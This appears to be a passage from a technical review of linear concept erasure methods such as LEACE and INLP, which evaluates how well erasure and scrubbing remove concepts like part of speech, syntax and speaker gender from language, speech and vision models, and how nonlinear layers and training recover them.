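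INLP gave much weaker evidence on the same data. When the word was visible, removing fine tags with INLP reduced accuracy to 14.6%, but removing the same number of random directions reduced it further, to 4.9%. Judged against this control, the INLP result doesn't show that BERT needs fine tags. Elazar and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion from a run in which INLP removed fewer directions. LEACE removes so few directions that removing the same number at random barely harms the model, which makes the comparison meaningful. The figures come from a single run, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that other runs gave similar results.

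The BERT experiments follow the main set-up of Elazar and colleagues, which edits the output of the last block. In a talk about that work, they explain that the model then only multiplies this output by a matrix. No later block can restore the concept, so the edit tests whether the output head uses it. Scrubbing LLaMA and Pythia does nearly the reverse, editing the inputs to the blocks but not the input to the output head. The BERT results therefore support the claim that language models use part of speech, but they don't confirm the size of the effect in LLaMA or Pythia.

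### Giving the labels back

The second control in amnesic probing, the gold-label test, supplies the true tag alongside each erased state and retrains BERT's output layer to use it.

For visible words, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that accuracy after LEACE rose to 96.8% for both coarse and fine tags and 96.6% for dependency labels. This exceeds the unedited model's 94.12% because the labels and the retraining help even when nothing has been erased. Elazar and colleagues found that the same help raised an unedited BERT's accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Recovery after LEACE is therefore nearly, but probably not fully, complete.

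Retraining also makes the test too lenient. After INLP removed dependency labels, accuracy was below 9%, and the rank of the test states had fallen from 739 to about 110. Restoring the labels and training a new output layer raised accuracy to 87%. A label with 41 possible values can't identify a word, so most of the information needed to reach 87% must have survived in the remaining dimensions, where the old output layer couldn't use it. Much of the recovery can therefore come from the new output layer adapting to the distorted states. Retraining on the erased states without restoring the labels would show how much.

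Neither Belrose and colleagues nor Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the gold-label test on a model scrubbed at every layer. The test would be harder on such a model because the experimenter would have to add the labels back at every block and retrain the blocks to use them. The retrained model might then solve the task differently from the original.

### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) propose scoring an edit before looking at the model's predictions. *Completeness* is how thoroughly the edit changes the target property, and *selectivity* is how little it changes other properties. They measure both with validation probes, classifiers that they train on unedited hidden states and then apply to edited ones.

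Their experiment uses sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property is the number of the subject, "boy". The property that should stay the same is the number of the noun before the verb, "keys". For an eraser, full completeness means that the probe gives singular and plural equal probability. If the probe gives singular a probability $p$, the score for that state is

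$$c = 1 - 2\,\lvert p - \tfrac{1}{2} \rvert.$$

At BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. RLACE, an eraser that finds the best subspace by training a probe and a projection against each other, scored 0.30 and 0.78. AlterRep, which builds on INLP but pushes each state towards the concept's opposite value instead of erasing the concept, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE.

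A low completeness score does not imply that the concept is still present. Suppose that after erasure the probe predicts "singular" with 95% confidence for a random half of the sentences and "plural" with 95% confidence for the rest. Its output contains no information about the subject's true number, yet every state scores only 0.1. Canby and colleagues suspect that erasers score badly because every real sentence has a subject with a number, so the probes were never trained on states like the ones an eraser produces.

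Like those probes, the blocks of a scrubbed language model were trained on unedited states, and LEACE doesn't guarantee that they will treat an erased state as having no part of speech. They may treat it as having the wrong one, which would help explain why three scrubbed Pythia models did worse than a table of word frequencies.

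## What later studies found, and what the eraser leaves behind

At the end of *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues called for scrubbing to be tested on concepts much narrower than part of speech, with behavioural checks on whether it changes a model in the expected ways. If that worked, they suggested scrubbing a model during training, so that it has to learn its task under "conceptual constraints". They did not know whether training would lead the model to encode the concept nonlinearly, bypassing the constraint.

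Two later studies ran the full concept-scrubbing procedure, one on syntax and the other on speaker gender. Other researchers erased a concept at a single layer and measured how much of it remained, in some cases during training.

### Syntax in small translation and parsing models

Kumon and Yanaka tested how small transformers handle sentence structures that are missing from their training data. They trained models to translate English into Japanese or to turn English sentences into logical forms, a task called semantic parsing. In the training sentences, prepositional phrases modify only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences they modify an indirect object ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or the subject ("the friend in the room broke a cup").

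The translation model got 99.9% of familiar structures exactly right, but only 47.0% of the sentences with modified indirect objects and none of those with modified subjects. Kumon and Yanaka then searched for a subnetwork that generalizes better by switching off some of the model's weights. They used part of the test sentences to choose which weights to switch off and measured accuracy on the rest. The translation subnetworks reached 91.4% for indirect objects and 57.0% for subjects, and the parsing subnetworks reached 91.2% and 12.4%.

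They scrubbed these subnetworks to test whether the better scores depended on syntax. Removing all constituency information, meaning where each phrase begins and ends, reduced accuracy to almost zero in every case. Removing all dependency information, meaning the grammatical relation of each word, did the same in parsing but not in translation.

Kumon and Yanaka also tried narrower concepts, as Belrose and colleagues had asked. For sentences with modified indirect objects, they removed only the constituency information about phrases that modify indirect objects. This lowered accuracy much less than removing all constituency information did. They argue that accuracy would have dropped to zero if the subnetwork relied fully on grammatical rules, so it must also use some shortcut that doesn't depend on syntax. But the narrow eraser leaves the other phrase boundaries in place, and the model may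 be able to infer the missing ones from them. For modified subjects, the equivalent narrow removal lowered accuracy almost as much as removing all constituency information.

Two of their results are hard to explain as general damage from the edit. When they removed constituency information about phrases that modify *direct* objects, accuracy on sentences with modified subjects rose, and the gain in parsing was considerable. They infer that the subnetwork had tied the structure too closely to direct objects.

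In the second case, they gave the models a hint by adding training sentences in which relative clauses modify indirect objects. This raised the models' accuracy on modified indirect objects by about 40%. But after they scrubbed the information about phrases that modify indirect objects, the models trained with the hint did only slightly better than those trained without it. Scrubbing therefore removed most of the hint's benefit, as one would expect from a working eraser.

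The scores near zero are weaker evidence, because one wrong word makes the whole sentence count as wrong. To check whether the erasure also damaged other information, Kumon and Yanaka tested whether a linear classifier could still translate the content words one by one from the last encoder layer, a task that needs no syntax. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the classifier translated every content word correctly.

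| Model | No edit | Constituency removed | Dependency removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 90.1 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Subnetwork for indirect objects | 87.9 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| Subnetwork for subjects | 88.0 | 81.2 | 88.2 |

The whole model lost only 1.3 points, but the subnetworks that the main conclusions are based on lost 4.1 and 6.8. The classifier was also newly trained on the scrubbed states, so its success means that the encoder still holds the information about individual words. The model's own decoder kept its old weights and may not be able to use that information.

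Kumon and Yanaka also trained a linear probe to find syntax in the last encoder layer after scrubbing. In almost every condition, the probe did not label all the words correctly in any test sentence, and in its best condition it did so in 9.7% of them. They conclude that nonlinearly encoded syntax should have a negligible effect. The probe's results can't support this, because LEACE makes linear probes fail whether or not a nonlinear one would succeed. The scoring is also very strict. A probe that labels 70% of words correctly, with independent errors, would get every word of a ten-word sentence right less than 3% of the time.

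Their better argument is that if the models could have used nonlinear traces of syntax, removing all the linear information would not have reduced accuracy to almost zero. But this argument doesn't apply to the narrow removals, where such traces could account for some of the remaining accuracy.

### Speaker gender in speech recognizers

Krishnan and colleagues scrubbed gender from Wav2Vec2 and from HuBERT, another transformer for speech recognition. The early layers rebuilt gender almost completely, but the last two layers could not.

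They tested whether the models still recognized speech by measuring the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words, on two collections of recordings.

| Model | Recordings | No edit | Scrubbed | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | TIMIT | 23.96 | 24.18 | 1% |
| Wav2Vec2 | Librispeech | 2.76 | 2.77 | 0.4% |
| HuBERT | TIMIT | 19.23 | 21.57 | 12% |
| HuBERT | Librispeech | 2.07 | 2.90 | 40% |

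Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect as slight in most cases. That is accurate for Wav2Vec2, but HuBERT makes 40% more errors on Librispeech, going from fewer errors than Wav2Vec2 to slightly more. The increase is less than one error per 100 words. But each eraser removes only one dimension, because gender has two classes in these data, and a 40% increase is large for such a small edit.

They report no random-erasure control, so it is unclear why HuBERT performs worse after erasure. It may use gender to interpret speech sounds. It may also depend on something correlated with gender, such as voice pitch, which LEACE would also partly remove.

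The tiny effect on Wav2Vec2 is ambiguous too. If an early layer can rebuild gender from its scrubbed input, it can also use gender in its own computation before the next eraser removes it. A scrubbed model that works as well as before may therefore still use gender. Krishnan and colleagues draw a narrower and safer conclusion. The output head is linear and reads scrubbed states, so the small change in errors suggests that gender and linguistic information overlap little in the last layer.

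They also looked into why the late layers failed to rebuild gender. They took ten evenly spaced frames (short slices of audio, the equivalent of tokens) from each recording and trained a probe on each position. Every position carried gender in the early layers, but only the first and last frames did in the last four, so the late layers had far fewer places to recover it from.

### How an erased concept comes back

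Two classes with equal means can still have different shapes, which a nonlinear layer can read. For example, suppose that one coordinate of the hidden state is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often for nouns and always 0 for verbs. Both means are 0, so LEACE changes nothing. A feedforward network that uses the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can compute

$$\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) = |x|.$$

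This equals 1 for every noun and 0 for every verb. Once the block has added the result to the hidden state, a linear probe can separate nouns from verbs perfectly. LEACE can't prevent this, because it applies the same affine map to every state. It can make the class means equal, but any difference in the classes' spread outside the directions it collapses will remain.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) measured how much information survives in this way in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The study erased gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or the safety of a response from hidden states at one layer halfway through each model. After LEACE, a small neural network trained on the erased states still beat the majority guess by 18.6 percentage points on average. Its accuracy fell to chance in only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and concept.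 Linear erasure removed nearly all the information about sycophancy, so the average for gender and safety must be around 28 points.

Their results also support the explanation in terms of shape. They added a second eraser that removes the two directions in which the spread of the two classes differs most. The probe's average advantage then fell from 18.6 to 8.9 points, so about half of what LEACE had left behind was in those two directions.

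Krishnan and colleagues also found nonlinear traces in their scrubbed speech models. A small neural network could detect gender in the erased inputs, mostly in the early layers, which also rebuilt it. Gender was even more detectable in the layers' outputs than this network had found it to be in the inputs. The researchers attribute the gap to the larger capacity of a transformer layer. Attention may also contribute, because it can compare frames, while their probes received only an average over all frames.

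Attention can also bring a concept back from other tokens, as described earlier, and this needs no difference in shape. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) observed a very fast recovery in AION-1, a transformer that processes a galaxy image as 576 patches. The concept was the galaxy's spatial extent, which is a number, not a class. LEACE can erase numerical concepts too, with a guarantee that covers least-squares regression. They erased spatial extent only at the output of the first block and scored linear probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation the probe explains.

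Erasure reduced $R^2$ from 0.903 to 0. It had returned to 0.909 right after the attention part of the second block, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

This may be because the eraser removed spatial extent from the plain average over all tokens, but attention computes weighted averages, which can still carry it. Suppose a large galaxy gives two tokens the values 1 and −1, and a small one gives them −1 and 1. The plain average is 0 in both cases. If attention puts 90% of its weight on the first token, the weighted average is 0.8 for the large galaxy and −0.8 for the small one.

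The edit still had a lasting effect. At the end of the network, the $R^2$ of a probe for redshift, which the model helps astronomers predict, fell by 0.054. It fell by only 0.011 with a control eraser fitted on shuffled labels. The rebuilt information was therefore almost as readable as the original but could not fully replace it, so erasing a concept can still have an effect even if a linear probe can recover it later.

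### Leakage through correlated concepts

A concept that LEACE hides across a whole dataset can still be detectable within part of it, as with the nurses' biographies mentioned earlier. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in image embeddings, the output vectors of vision models. After LEACE, they could still detect the erased attribute among images that shared the same value of a correlated attribute. This happened with all four general-purpose vision models they tested on photographs of faces.

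They also prove that a linear eraser can't avoid the problem without a cost. Take an erased concept $Z$ and a second concept $W$, both with values 0 and 1. Suppose the states hide $Z$ within each group of $W$, so that the mean state depends only on $W$ and equals $m_0$ or $m_1$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z{=}0] = \big(P(W{=}1 \mid Z{=}1) - P(W{=}1 \mid Z{=}0)\big)\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

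Hiding $Z$ in the dataset as a whole requires the left-hand side to be zero. If the two concepts are correlated, the first factor on the right is not zero, so $m_1$ must equal $m_0$, and no linear classifier can read $W$. An eraser therefore either destroys the linear signal for $W$ or leaves $Z$ linearly readable for anyone who knows $W$.

The same pattern appears in text. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that, on a standard set of biographies, most erasure methods leave much of the concept readable within each task class, even though they meet the linear condition overall. A transformer block could use this remaining information, because its nonlinear parts can process the same direction differently depending on the correlated concept.

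### Nonlinear erasers

An eraser that also worked against nonlinear classifiers would close most of these routes. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can do this without harming the rest of the representation, unless the experimenter knows in detail how the data was generated. They note that, in the worst case, hidden states could contain the concept in encrypted form.

Avitan and colleagues have since come close in practice. Their method repeatedly trains a small neural network to find the concept and adjusts each hidden state to hide it, moving the state only in directions in which nearby natural states vary. With LEACE and the eraser for differences in spread applied first, it brought a fresh nonlinear probe to chance in 35 of the 39 cases, while lowering accuracy by at most 10 points on a second concept it was meant to preserve. The method has no guarantee, so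 a different kind of probe might still find the concept. It also takes about eight minutes on one graphics processor to erase gender at one layer, compared with a few seconds for LEACE. Scrubbing would require running it at every layer, on far more data.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove a guarantee against nonlinear classifiers, but only under strong assumptions. The concept must be independent of everything else in the hidden state, and their model must reconstruct the state perfectly when given the concept. Part of speech violates the first assumption because it is closely tied to the identity of the word.

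### Erasing concepts during training

A model in training can adapt its weights to find nonlinear traces of an erased concept, while a frozen model can only use those its existing weights already pick up. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, tested how much difference this makes by applying LEACE to training images instead of hidden states. They erased class information from the images, so that every class had the same average image, and then trained networks to predict the class.

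All the networks tested still learned after erasure, but more slowly and with a higher final loss. The study measured learning speed by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when learning is slower. On one image set with normalized pixels, LEACE increased this area by 19% for a simple feedforward network but by only 2% for ConvNeXt V2, a modern image classifier. Linear erasure may therefore barely slow a network trained to find the erased concept.

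Stronger erasure sometimes made the class easier to predict. Quirke and Belrose derived an eraser that equalizes the spread of the classes as well as their means, using a different map for each class. ConvNeXt V2 eventually reached a lower loss on images edited this way than on unedited ones, because the maps had left traces of the class. EleutherAI warns in a blog post of the same effect in a version of LEACE that uses each example's true label. Ordinary LEACE applies the same map to every example, so it can't add information about the concept.

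In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) erased a concept from hidden states during training, which is closer to what Belrose and colleagues had proposed. They also cite earlier methods that remove concepts during training, including one by Casademunt and colleagues (2025). They trained DINOv2, a vision transformer, to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land, so the background predicts the answer as well as the bird does. They used LEACE to erase the background at one layer, block 9, and left all the weights free to change.

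At that layer, a newly trained linear probe scored 0.59 at detecting the background, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could read the background again. The class means had become equal, but the two classes still varied in different directions, and later layers turned this difference back into a linear signal.

Fel and colleagues call this circumvention. The nonlinear probe's high score isn't enough to establish that training caused it, since Avitan and colleagues found similar traces in models they did not train. But Fel and colleagues report that training strengthens the nonlinear code when the experimenter keeps refitting the eraser, which is the outcome Belrose and colleagues had considered possible.

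Circumvention did not happen everywhere. When Fel and colleagues erased the background at the last layer, the nonlinear probe also failed, so the model had apparently stopped encoding the background there.

Neither of these experiments placed an eraser at every layer during training, and doing so might not stop circumvention. If a block's input contains the concept in nonlinear form, the block can read it, use it and write a linear copy to its output. The next eraser would remove that copy but leave any nonlinear trace for the following block to read.
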